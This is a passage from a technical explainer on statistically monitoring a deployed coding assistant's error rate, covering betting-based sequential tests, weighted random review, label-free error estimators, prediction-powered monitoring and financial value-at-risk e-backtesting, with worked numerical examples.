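The number of reviews hardly changes, but at 50 tasks a day the wait in the last row is more than a year. When every task has the same review probability, the company doesn't need weights. It can ignore the unreviewed tasks and bet only on the reviewed ones, which is slightly faster and takes 1,450 tasks with a 10% sample.

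#### Reviewing suspicious outputs more often

Weights become useful when the company reviews some outputs more often than others. Suppose an automatic scanner flags 20% of outputs, and these contain 80% of the exceedances. If the company reviews 25% of the flagged outputs and 6.25% of the others, it still reviews 10% of all tasks. Each reviewed exceedance now counts 4 times if it was flagged and 16 times if it wasn't, instead of 10 times. When the true exceedance rate is 10%, the alarm takes about 830 tasks instead of 1,540.

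However, assurance takes longer. The gambler who bets on clean tasks must be able to survive the largest possible Z_t, so the smallest review probability limits her stake. Even if reviewers find no exceedances, her first assurance takes about 960 tasks, compared with 600 when every task has a 10% chance of review.

Reviewing only the flagged outputs saves money but overstates the exceedance rate. For an assistant with an overall exceedance rate of 4%, the rate among flagged outputs would be 16%. A betting test that assumes the reviewed tasks are typical would raise a false alarm after about 46 reviews, less than a week into the deployment.

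Counting unflagged outputs as clean makes the alarm valid again but doesn't make the assurance valid. If an update introduces bugs that the scanner doesn't recognize, the true rate could be 10% while reviewers find exceedances in only 3% of tasks. Weighting can't correct this, because the weight is the inverse of the review probability, which is zero for unflagged outputs. Reviewing even 1% of these outputs at random would make Z_t unbiased again, but Z_t would occasionally take the value 100.

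#### Weighted bands and interrupted repairs

An operator who wants to check limits chosen after looking at the data needs a weighted band. Hultberg and colleagues extend their search-tree band, which covers the running average of drifting distributions, to observations with weights. The weights must be nonnegative and have a conditional mean of 1, but they need no upper limit. The weights A_t/π_t meet both conditions. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1, the averaged probability of a loss above x is at least

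(G − κ·V/t − ρ)/(1 + κ),

where G is the weighted share of losses above x and V is the sum of their squared weights, both leaving out losses that split the gap around x. The other terms are κ = (−λ − log(1 − λ))/λ and ρ = (N·log 2 + log(2/α))/(λt), where N is again the number of splits.

Here too, the squared weights widen the band when review probabilities are small. Suppose the weighted share of exceedances after 10,000 tasks is 10%. With a suitable λ, the lower bound is about 7.5% if the company has reviewed every task and 4.4% if it has reviewed one in ten. In the second case, the band would not yet raise an alarm against a 5% limit, although a betting test of that limit alone would typically have raised one after about 1,540 tasks.

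Hultberg and colleagues use similar weights for right-censored times, where the record shows only that an event had not happened when observation stopped. For example, some developers' timers might stop at the end of a shift, so the log records only "at least 20 minutes". If a timer has an 80% chance of running beyond 30 minutes, regardless of how long the repair takes, the company sees only 80% of the repairs that exceed 30 minutes and can compensate by counting each of those 1.25 times. The company must know the distribution of the stopping times, and the stopping times must be independent of the repair times given the past. The correction therefore fails if developers stop the timer because a repair is going badly.

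### Monitoring an error estimator

When nobody can review any outputs in time, the operator has to use a proxy, and the obvious choice is a second model that predicts the loss from the input. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that this model only has to rank most bad cases above most good ones, even if it predicts the size of the loss poorly.

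They train the estimator on part of a labelled baseline dataset and use the rest to choose two thresholds, one on the true loss and one on the estimated loss. Most observations whose estimated loss is above its threshold, and which are therefore flagged, should also have a high loss, meaning a true loss above its own threshold. They judge a pair of thresholds by its power, the share of high losses that are flagged, and its false discovery proportion, the share of flagged observations whose loss is not high. The true-loss threshold is a quantile of the baseline losses at a level of at least 0.5. They search a grid of pairs and choose the one with the highest power among those with a false discovery proportion below 0.2. The company already has a true-loss threshold of 30 minutes, so it would search only for the threshold on the estimated loss.

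Suppose 50 of 1,000 baseline tasks are exceedances, and the estimator flags 37 tasks, of which 30 are exceedances and seven are not. Its power is 0.6 and its false discovery proportion is 0.19. During deployment, the company sees only the flagged share. The argument from there to the exceedance rate has three steps:

1. The exceedance rate is at least the share of tasks that are both flagged and exceedances.
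2. That share equals the flagged share minus the share of false discoveries.
3. By assumption, the share of false discoveries, averaged over the deployment so far, is no larger than in the baseline.

The exceedance rate is therefore at least the flagged share minus 0.7%. Amoukou and colleagues put a confidence sequence around the flagged share and fixed-sample bounds around the baseline quantities. As in the tests against a baseline, they raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance.

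The first version of the test compares the result with the baseline exceedance rate of 5%. If the true rate doubles to 10% and the estimator works as before, it flags 6.7% of tasks, which gives a lower limit of 6%, above the baseline. At a true rate of 8%, the lower limit would be only 4.8%, so the test would miss the deterioration however long it ran.

The second version compares 6% with the 3% of baseline tasks that were correctly flagged exceedances. This makes it much more powerful, but it tests a different claim. If the estimator began to catch 90% of exceedances instead of 60%, the correctly flagged share would rise from 3% to 4.5%, and the test could raise an alarm even though the exceedance rate had not changed.

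The choice of baseline bounds also matters when exceedances are rare. Amoukou and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points for 1,000 tasks at an error level of 2.5%. The second test includes this margin twice, so it would need a gap of more than nine points and couldn't detect a rise from 3% to 6%. Exact binomial bounds would be 4.3% for the correctly flagged exceedances and 1.4% for the false discoveries, which would make detection possible.

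#### The assumption on false discoveries

The third step fails when more tasks look difficult but turn out fine. For example, the estimator may have learned that tasks in an old programming language go badly. If a new customer brings many easy tasks in that language, the flagged share rises and the company gets a false alarm. The assumption can fail even if the estimator stays equally reliable, because it limits false discoveries as a share of all tasks. If the estimator flags twice as many tasks with the same false discovery proportion, that share doubles and violates the assumption.

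Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on their own data, where they knew the true losses. It held in about half the cases, and in the others the excess was often below one percentage point. They consider this small compared with their cap of 0.2, but the cap applies to flagged observations and the excess to all observations. One percentage point is also a fifth of the company's permitted exceedance rate. Subtracting the excess from the lower bound would restore the guarantee, but the size of the excess is unknown without labels.

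#### How well the estimator worked

To test the calibration, Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four datasets (house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health surveys) after removing much of the data for one subgroup at a time, then gradually brought that subgroup back in a simulated deployment. The error estimators were poor, consistently explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors (R² below 0.3). Their power still ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the false discovery proportion in deployment was almost always below 0.25, though it sometimes reached 0.4.

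They then compared the second version of their test with a detector that only averages the estimated errors. The natural shifts came from US census data. They trained one income model per state on 2014 data and applied each model to the other states and to several years.

| Shifts | Detector | Power | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning subgroups | Flagged share | 0.83 | 0.11 |
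| Returning subgroups | Average estimated error | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Census data | Flagged share | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| Census data | Average estimated error | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Tracking the flagged share clearly works better than averaging the estimates. But for the returning subgroups, a shift counted as harmful only if the same detector would have raised an alarm with the true errors. A power of 0.83 therefore means that the detector caught 83% of the shifts it would have caught with the true errors, and this figure may leave out many real deteriorations that it would have missed either way. On the census data, where any increase in error counted as harmful, the better detector missed about half of the harmful shifts.

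### When the model adapts itself

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) covers the monitoring of models that keep updating their parameters on unlabelled inputs during deployment. These updates can help a model cope with new conditions, but they can also ruin it. The quantity to monitor is therefore the average loss of a sequence of models, each measured on the data it handled.

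The proxy is the model's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to its preferred answer. An update can change the scale of this uncertainty, and some update methods deliberately make the model more confident. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the new model on the labelled baseline data and sets a new uncertainty threshold to separate high losses from low ones.

They also weaken the assumption. The true rate of high losses equals the flagged share, minus the false discoveries, plus the high losses that the proxy misses. Subtracting only the baseline's false discoveries therefore gives a valid lower limit as long as

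false discoveries now ≤ false discoveries in the baseline + high losses missed now,

with all three as shares of the observations, averaged over the deployment where they refer to now. For exceedances, this is exactly the condition under which the limit is correct. If the assistant has a 5% exceedance rate and the estimator misses 40% of the exceedances, false discoveries may rise from 0.7% to 2.7% before the limit is wrong. The same condition is enough for the first test of Amoukou and colleagues.

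The experiments used photographs with added noise, school yearbook portraits and satellite images. Under the heaviest noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It raised no alarm on unchanged photographs or on the satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues set the learning rate so high that the model soon gave every photograph the same label. The monitor detected this shortly afterwards, even though it relied on the failing model's uncertainty.

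The assumption of Schirmer and colleagues held in most settings, apart from slight violations early on and a lasting one under the heaviest noise for a model that did not adapt. The assumption of Amoukou and colleagues failed in nearly every setting, and their bound caused a false alarm on unchanged photographs for one adaptation method. But that bound was designed for models that don't change. Uncertainty was also a poor proxy for methods that adapt only a model's last layer, so Schirmer and colleagues had to replace it with a measure of distance to the nearest class. They acknowledge that checking the assumption for a given proxy requires labels.

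### Correcting a proxy with a few true losses

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a proxy with a small random sample of true labels. For the company, the proxy could be a language model that judges whether a task will take more than 30 minutes to repair. Out of every ten tasks, an engineer reviews one at random and the judge scores all ten. The estimated exceedance rate for that batch is

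Y = η·(share of the nine unreviewed tasks that the judge calls exceedances) + (1 if the reviewed task is an exceedance) − η·(1 if the judge calls it an exceedance).

The number η, fixed before the batch, determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. If the judge labels too many tasks as exceedances, the first term is too high on average, but the last term subtracts the excess. The expected value of Y is therefore the true exceedance rate however bad the judge is, though an informative judge reduces the variance.

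Zhang and colleagues put an empirical-Bernstein bound around the running average of these estimates and compare it with a baseline. The false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about the judge, but the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution, so the engineer can't choose which task to review.

In the experiments, each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. A small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the labelled cases alone. With η adjusted to past data, the average alarm time fell from 509 steps with the weakest judge to 450 with the strongest. In a similar test on noisy images, the gain was about 40 steps, while the label-free method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm within the period.

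#### Rare exceedances

These gains are modest because Y can range from −η to 1 + η. Zhang and colleagues have to rescale that range to the unit interval before applying their bound, which also shrinks the difference they want to detect. The table uses their approximate formula for the delay to give the number of ten-task batches until the alarm, for a 5% limit and a true exceedance rate of 10%. It assumes that the judge calls 10% of tasks exceedances.

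| Judge | η = 1 | Best η |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the truth | 684 | 293 (η = 0) |
| Finds 80% of exceedances | 334 | 252 (η = 0.4) |
| Always right | 220 | 192 (η = 0.7) |

The method takes 293 batches to raise the alarm if it ignores the judge, so relying fully on a fairly good judge delays the alarm. A gambler who bets only on the reviewed tasks, as in the test of the 30-minute promise, needs about 145 batches. For a single fixed limit, she raises the alarm sooner than this version of the method does, even when its judge is perfect.

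The company can combine the two ideas by letting her bet on Y, using the factor 1 + λ(Y − 0.05) with λ at most 1/(0.05 + η). With η = 0.7, λ = 1.15 and the judge that finds 80% of exceedances, she needs about 115 batches. If the judge's answers are unrelated to the truth, the same bet loses money on average and she will probably never raise the alarm, but her false-alarm guarantee still holds.

### Which guarantees survive a bad proxy

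Without observing any true losses, no method can guarantee both few false alarms and reliable detection. Two deployments could have identical tasks and outputs, yet the code might need ten minutes of repair in the first and contain hidden bugs that take an hour to fix in the second. A rule that uses only tasks and outputs raises an alarm with the same probability in both. If its chance of a false alarm in the first deployment is at most 5%, so is its chance of detecting the problem in the second. The assumptions of Amoukou and colleagues and of Schirmer and colleagues exclude some of these cases, but their guarantees hold only while the assumptions do. Their methods also give only lower bounds on the exceedance rate, which can support an alarm but cannot show that the rate is acceptably low.

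When reviews are random and their probabilities are known, the guarantees for alarms and assurances both hold, even if the proxy that sets the probabilities or supplies the predictions is poor. A poor proxy only makes alarms and assurances take longer.

The company's error estimator can therefore be more useful for choosing which tasks to review than for replacing review. In the baseline it flagged 3.7% of tasks, or about two a day, few enough for an engineer to check them all. Suppose the company also reviews 5% of the other tasks at random and counts each exceedance found there 20 times. If the exceedance rate rises to 10% and the estimator still flags 60% of exceedances, the gambler raises the alarm after about 620 tasks and 70 reviews. A uniform 10% sample would take about 1,540 tasks and 154 reviews.

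## Limits that depend on the input

Suppose one in six of the assistant's tasks is a database migration and the others are routine. If 2% of routine tasks and 20% of migrations need more than 30 minutes of repair, the overall exceedance rate is

(5/6)·2% + (1/6)·20% = 5%.

The company keeps its promise, although one migration in five exceeds the limit. Perhaps both types exceeded it 5% of the time until an update made routine code better and migrations worse. The overall rate would be the same before and after, so a method that tracks only that rate could not detect the change.

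A gambler who knows each task's type before she bets can detect it. She bets nothing on routine tasks and 3.16 on each migration, the best bet for a rate of 20%. Her log wealth grows by an average of 0.14 per migration, so she raises an alarm after about 21 migrations, or 130 tasks. If the types arrive at random, a gambler who doesn't know them is playing a fair game and has at most a 5% chance of ever raising the alarm.

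However, the first gambler's alarm tests a stricter promise. Like the gambler who bet only on Fridays, she can win even when the average stays within the limit. The company has to decide beforehand whether it promises customers a 95th percentile of 30 minutes only overall or also for migrations.

### A predicted quantile as the limit

If there are only a few types of task, the company can set a limit for each type and monitor them separately. Rare types take longer to monitor. If migrations were 1% of tasks, collecting 21 of them would take 2,100 tasks. Providing an assurance for every type also requires at least 59 clean tasks of each. Migrations are one in six tasks, so collecting 59 takes about 350 tasks.

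Tasks also differ in programming language, codebase size and much else, so a list of types soon becomes unmanageable. The company can instead train a model to predict the 95th percentile of repair time, q̂_t, from what it knows before each task t. If repair times are exponential within each type, correct predictions would be 23 minutes for routine tasks and 56 for migrations. An exceedance is now a task with L_t > q̂_t, and the gambler's wealth is the same product as before with q̂_i in place of q0. Ville's inequality still applies as long as the model makes each prediction before anyone knows the loss.

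With predicted limits, we can tell whether the assistant has got worse or the tasks have got harder. If half of all tasks were migrations, the share above 30 minutes would rise to 11% even if the assistant did no worse on either type of task, but the share above the predicted limits would still be 5%.

A model that keeps learning can hide a real decline. If migration repairs took twice as long and the model raised its limit from 56 minutes to 112, the exceedance rate would return to 5%. To detect deterioration, the company should freeze the model at release. The company also needs a tolerance, such as a permitted exceedance rate of 7%, because a frozen model's errors would otherwise eventually trigger an alarm.

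### Value-at-risk and its tests

Banks have monitored predicted quantiles for decades. The value-at-risk at level p is the p-quantile of a portfolio's loss, usually over the next day, and a backtest compares a bank's value-at-risk forecasts with its actual losses. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) traces the statistical tests back to Kupiec (1995), who tested whether losses exceed the forecast at the rate 1 − p, and Christoffersen (1998), who also tested whether these exceedances are independent. Clustered exceedances can show that a bank's model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile.

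Engle and Manganelli (2004) went further by regressing each centred exceedance (the indicator minus its promised probability) on earlier ones and on other variables known in advance, as described in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). If the forecasts are right, all the coefficients are zero. According to *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017), such conditional tests should be better at detecting a bank's failure to use all the information it had.

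These tests are designed for a single look at a fixed sample. *GARCH-UGH* (2021) notes that Christoffersen's statistic has a chi-squared distribution only in large samples. However, a correct 99% forecast would produce only two or three exceedances in 250 trading days.

#### The e-backtesting value

Wang and colleagues replace the single look with a wealth process. Their basic quantity for a quantile forecast is

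e_t = 1{L_t > q̂_t}/(1 − p),

whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecast is at or above the true quantile. The tester invests a share u_t of her wealth in it and keeps the rest, which multiplies her wealth by 1 − u_t + u_t·e_t. This is the familiar factor 1 + λ_t·(1{L_t > q̂_t} − (1 − p)) with λ_t = u_t/(1 − p). Investing everything gives λ_t = 1/(1 − p), so e_t by itself is the largest permitted bet.

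Wang and colleagues also prove that no other function of the loss and the forecast can do better. To see why for the 95th percentile, let A be the largest factor the tester can receive when the loss is within the limit, and B the largest when it is above. The hypothesis allows a 95% chance of receiving A and a 5% chance of receiving B, so 0.95A + 0.05B ≤ 1. It also allows every loss to be within the limit, so A ≤ 1. If A = 1 − u, then B is at most 1 + 19u, which is what she gets by investing u in e_t. Assigning a larger factor to a repair that takes a day than to one just over the limit would gain nothing, because the longer repair could still receive at most 1 + 19u and the shorter one would have to receive less.

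Wang and colleagues choose u_t by maximizing average log growth on past data in two ways, each with its own account. The first uses how often earlier losses exceeded their own limits. The second uses how often earlier losses would have exceeded today's limit, which helps when a forecaster announces an unusually low limit for no good reason. For the company, though, the second method would lead to bets against a correct forecast. The correct limit for routine tasks is 23 minutes, but about 9% of all past tasks would exceed it because many migrations take longer. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the two accounts.

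They simulated 1,000 series of 500 trading days with volatile, skewed losses and tested forecasts of the 99th percentile. The forecaster used the right kind of time-series model but sometimes the wrong distribution for its random shocks. The table shows the percentage of series in which wealth reached 10.

| Forecaster's distribution | Forecast as computed | Lowered by 10% | Raised by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
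| Normal | 75.0 | 94.3 | 41.4 |
| Symmetric, heavy tails | 40.2 | 76.1 | 11.9 |
| Right shape, estimated | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0 |
| True model | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0 |

The test usually flagged the normal model and rarely raised a false alarm. But two years of data were not enough to detect a forecaster who knew the true model and understated the risk by 10%. Wang and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2 and 5 as early warnings, but even with the true model, wealth reached 2 in 15% of series.

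#### Expected shortfall

Banking regulators have since replaced value-at-risk for market risk with expected shortfall, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives as the current global standard at the 97.5% level. For a continuous loss, expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond the quantile, so it reflects how bad the worst cases are. Wang and colleagues test a forecast r of it together with a forecast z of the quantile, using

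max(L_t − z, 0)/((1 − p)(r − z)).

Suppose the company forecasts a 95th percentile of 30 minutes and an average of 50 minutes for the worst 5% of tasks. The denominator is then 0.05 × (50 − 30) = 1, so a task that takes an hour has a value of 30 and one that takes ten hours has a value of 570. This test can detect catastrophic tasks that a quantile doesn't reflect. It also needs the quantile forecast, but *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes that requirement, which reduces log wealth somewhat.

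#### A general recipe

Casgrain, Larsson and Ziegel (2022), in *Sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales*, build tests for a class of quantities that includes means and quantiles. Many of these quantities have an identification function, which depends on the loss and a candidate value and has an expected value of zero when the candidate is the true value. For a quantile, this function is the centred exceedance. They test the hypothesis that, given the past, the candidate is correct for every observation.

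An investor divides her capital among gamblers who bet on the identification function, and she changes the shares before each observation, which Casgrain and colleagues compare to trading a portfolio. If she uses an online learning algorithm with a suitable regret bound, her wealth grows to infinity with probability one under a wide range of alternatives. The theorem guarantees an eventual alarm under these alternatives but gives no estimate of when it will occur.

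### What the auditor knows

Antonov and colleagues build on these tests but make the auditor's information part of the hypothesis. In each round of their game, a forecaster announces a limit, the auditor places a bet using whatever she knows, and then the loss becomes known. The forecaster may know more than the auditor. For example, a wholesaler who audits a shop's demand forecasts may see past sales but not its promotion calendar.

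In the paper's notation α is the quantile level and γ the error level, and its bets are on outcomes at or below the forecast. In terms of exceedances, the hypothesis is

P(L_t > q̂_t | what the auditor knows before task t) = 1 − p for every t.

The hypothesis that a limit is calibrated is different for each set of information. The 30-minute limit is calibrated for someone who doesn't know the task type, but someone who does can reject it for migrations. More information always makes the hypothesis stricter, because a rate that is 5% in every known situation is also 5% on average over them.

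The limit itself can help an auditor predict whether a task will exceed it. Suppose a forecaster announces a limit of zero minutes for a randomly chosen 5% of tasks and a year for the rest. If every repair takes more than zero minutes and less than a year, the overall exceedance rate is 5%. An auditor who sees each limit before betting can stake everything on an exceedance at the first zero limit and multiply their wealth by 20.

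An auditor with little information can still trust her alarms. Anyone who knows more could place the same bets, so if the forecasts are calibrated given the richer information, her bets are fair too. But she may have no chance of finding a fault. If the exceedance rate is exactly 5% given what she knows, every bet she can make is fair, and her expected log wealth cannot rise, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Her probability of ever raising an alarm is then at most α, even if the forecasts are badly wrong given more information.

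### Bets that are linear in features

To use her information, the auditor lists features of each task, φ_t, and bets a weighted sum of them,

λ_t = θ_1·φ_{t,1} + … + θ_d·φ_{t,d}.

Every feature must be known before the loss is, so the number of files the developer later had to correct cannot be used as a feature. An online learning algorithm adjusts the weights after each task, and large weights indicate which features expose the fault.

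For the company, one feature could be 1 for routine tasks and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 for migrations and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is now an equality, so bets can be negative. With the 30-minute limit, the best weights are −0.63 for routine tasks and 3.16 for migrations, and an alarm takes about 90 tasks. The theory of Antonov and colleagues requires bets between −1/2 and 1/2. With the best weights under that restriction, an alarm takes about 200 tasks.

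Linear bets can miss exceedance rates that depend on a combination of features. Suppose two teams use two languages, all four combinations are equally common, and the exceedance rate is 10% when the first team writes Python or the second writes Java, and zero otherwise. Each team and each language then has an overall rate of 5%. If the target rate is also 5%, no bet on a weighted sum of team and language has a positive expected gain. The auditor would need to add a feature for the combination of team and language.

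#### From regret to a detection time

Let m_t be the amount by which the exceedance rate is above 1 − p, given the features. Because log(1 + x) ≥ x − x² when x is between −1/2 and 1/2, a bet λ_t adds at least

λ_t·m_t − λ_t²

to expected log wealth. Antonov and colleagues call this the edge. Suppose that some fixed weights have an edge of at least κ on every task from task t₀ on, and that the learner's regret after T tasks is at most R_T. Let n be the first time, no earlier than t₀, from which

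log(1/α) + 2(t₀ − 1) + R_T ≤ κT/2

always holds. Then the probability that no alarm has come by any time T ≥ n is at most exp(−2κ²T), and the expected time to the alarm is at most n + 1/(2κ²).

The proof compares the learner with the fixed weights. The learner's log wealth is at least the fixed weights' total edge, plus a sum of chance fluctuations, minus the regret R_T. From time n on, the total edge exceeds the sum of the regret and the alarm threshold by at least κT/2, so the learner can miss the alarm only if the fluctuations sum to less than −κT/2. Each fluctuation has a range of at most 1/2, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds that probability by exp(−8(κT/2)²/T) = exp(−2κ²T).

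A second version of the theorem requires only that the total edge grows fast enough, so it also covers faults that come and go. If every sixth task is a migration, the best edges are 0.0056 on migrations and 0.0002 on routine tasks. Even for a learner with no regret, this version guarantees a 95% chance of an alarm only after about 300,000 tasks, while the growth rate suggests about 200. The guarantee is loose mostly because the proof ignores how small the variance of a rare exceedance is.

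### Three experiments

Antonov and colleagues first simulated outcomes without any forecasts, using a two-state chain whose states were "at or below the limit" and "above it". The long-run share in each state was correct, but each outcome depended on the one before. They varied the quantile level and the strength of the dependence, and ran each setting 50 times for up to 1,460 rounds at an error level of 1%. In most settings, a gambler who bet on a constant feature alone raised no alarm or only a very late one, as did the e-backtesting rule. A gambler who also used the previous outcome raised the alarm quickly in a large share of settings. At a 5% exceedance rate and a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring outcomes, the best such bets would need roughly 200 rounds.

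The first gambler in this experiment didn't use information she had. Under the paper's definitions, every auditor's record includes past outcomes, so she could have based each bet on the previous outcome. The theorem about powerless audits therefore doesn't strictly apply to her.

The second experiment checked for false alarms on simulated sales series with perfect forecasts. Demand depended on the season, promotions, prices and a slowly changing hidden factor. Gamblers who used these features raised no more false alarms than the guarantee allows. Demand was typically hundreds of units a day, so ties with the forecast were rare.

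For the third, they audited Chronos-2, a general forecasting model with 120 million parameters, on daily sales from 1,115 Rossmann drugstores. The model predicted one day ahead from the previous 365 observations, at 21 quantile levels, without training on these stores. The median store had 391 forecast days. The gamblers' 13 features included promotions, school holidays, Saturdays, and sales and customer numbers from earlier weeks. Chronos-2 had also received all 13, so it could have used them in its forecasts.

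At the middle quantile levels, the gambler without features rarely reached a wealth of 20. Gamblers that used promotions or Saturdays as features reached it in far more stores. On 500 of the simulated series, promotions and prices were the most informative features. A second model, Moirai-2, did worse, and on the simulated series even the gambler without features rejected it at most levels. Antonov and colleagues also tried other learners and settings during development, so the advantage of features might be smaller on new data.

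A monitor of the 95th percentile has less evidence than a monitor of these middle levels. A correct forecast would be too low on only about 20 of 391 days, and those days are split between promotions and ordinary trading.

### The price of many features

A gambler who uses every feature has to learn more weights. On the Rossmann data, this meant 15 weights, including one for a constant and one for the previous outcome. The regret bound for the online Newton step grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a gambler who bets on only the one relevant feature can be faster than one who uses them all.

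The auditor usually doesn't know which feature that is. If she ran 18 specialists and raised an alarm whenever any one's wealth reached 20, the false-alarm probability could be as high as 18 × 5% = 90%. Antonov and colleagues instead average the specialists' wealth, so the threshold stays at 20, as with a mixture of constant bets. They used 18 specialists on the Rossmann data, most of them with a single feature.

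With equal shares, a single successful specialist has to reach a wealth of 18 × 20 = 360 if the others lose everything. The required log wealth rises from 3.0 to 5.9, so the company's migration specialist would need about 42 migrations instead of 21, or about 71 if there were 1,000 specialists. The company can give promising features larger shares, but only before the data arrive.

An alarm from the average doesn't show which feature is responsible. To keep the chance of ever naming a wrong feature to at most 5%, the auditor can wait to name a feature until its specialist's own wealth reaches 360. The average will have reached its alarm threshold of 20 by then, so its alarm never comes later.

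When the specialists' wealth is averaged, the false-alarm guarantee holds if the forecasts are calibrated given all the features together. Antonov and colleagues claim that it also holds under the weaker hypothesis of calibration given each feature separately, but the example of the two teams is a counterexample. A specialist who knows only the team and another who knows only the language both see an exceedance rate of 5%. An operator who sees both features knows before each task whether the rate is 10% or zero. If both specialists always bet on exceedances, she can stop just before the first task with a rate of zero, and their average wealth then has an expected value above 1. The average is therefore not an e-process for the weaker hypothesis. An alarm from it is evidence against calibration given all the features together, and the forecasts may be miscalibrated only for a combination of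 features that no specialist observes.
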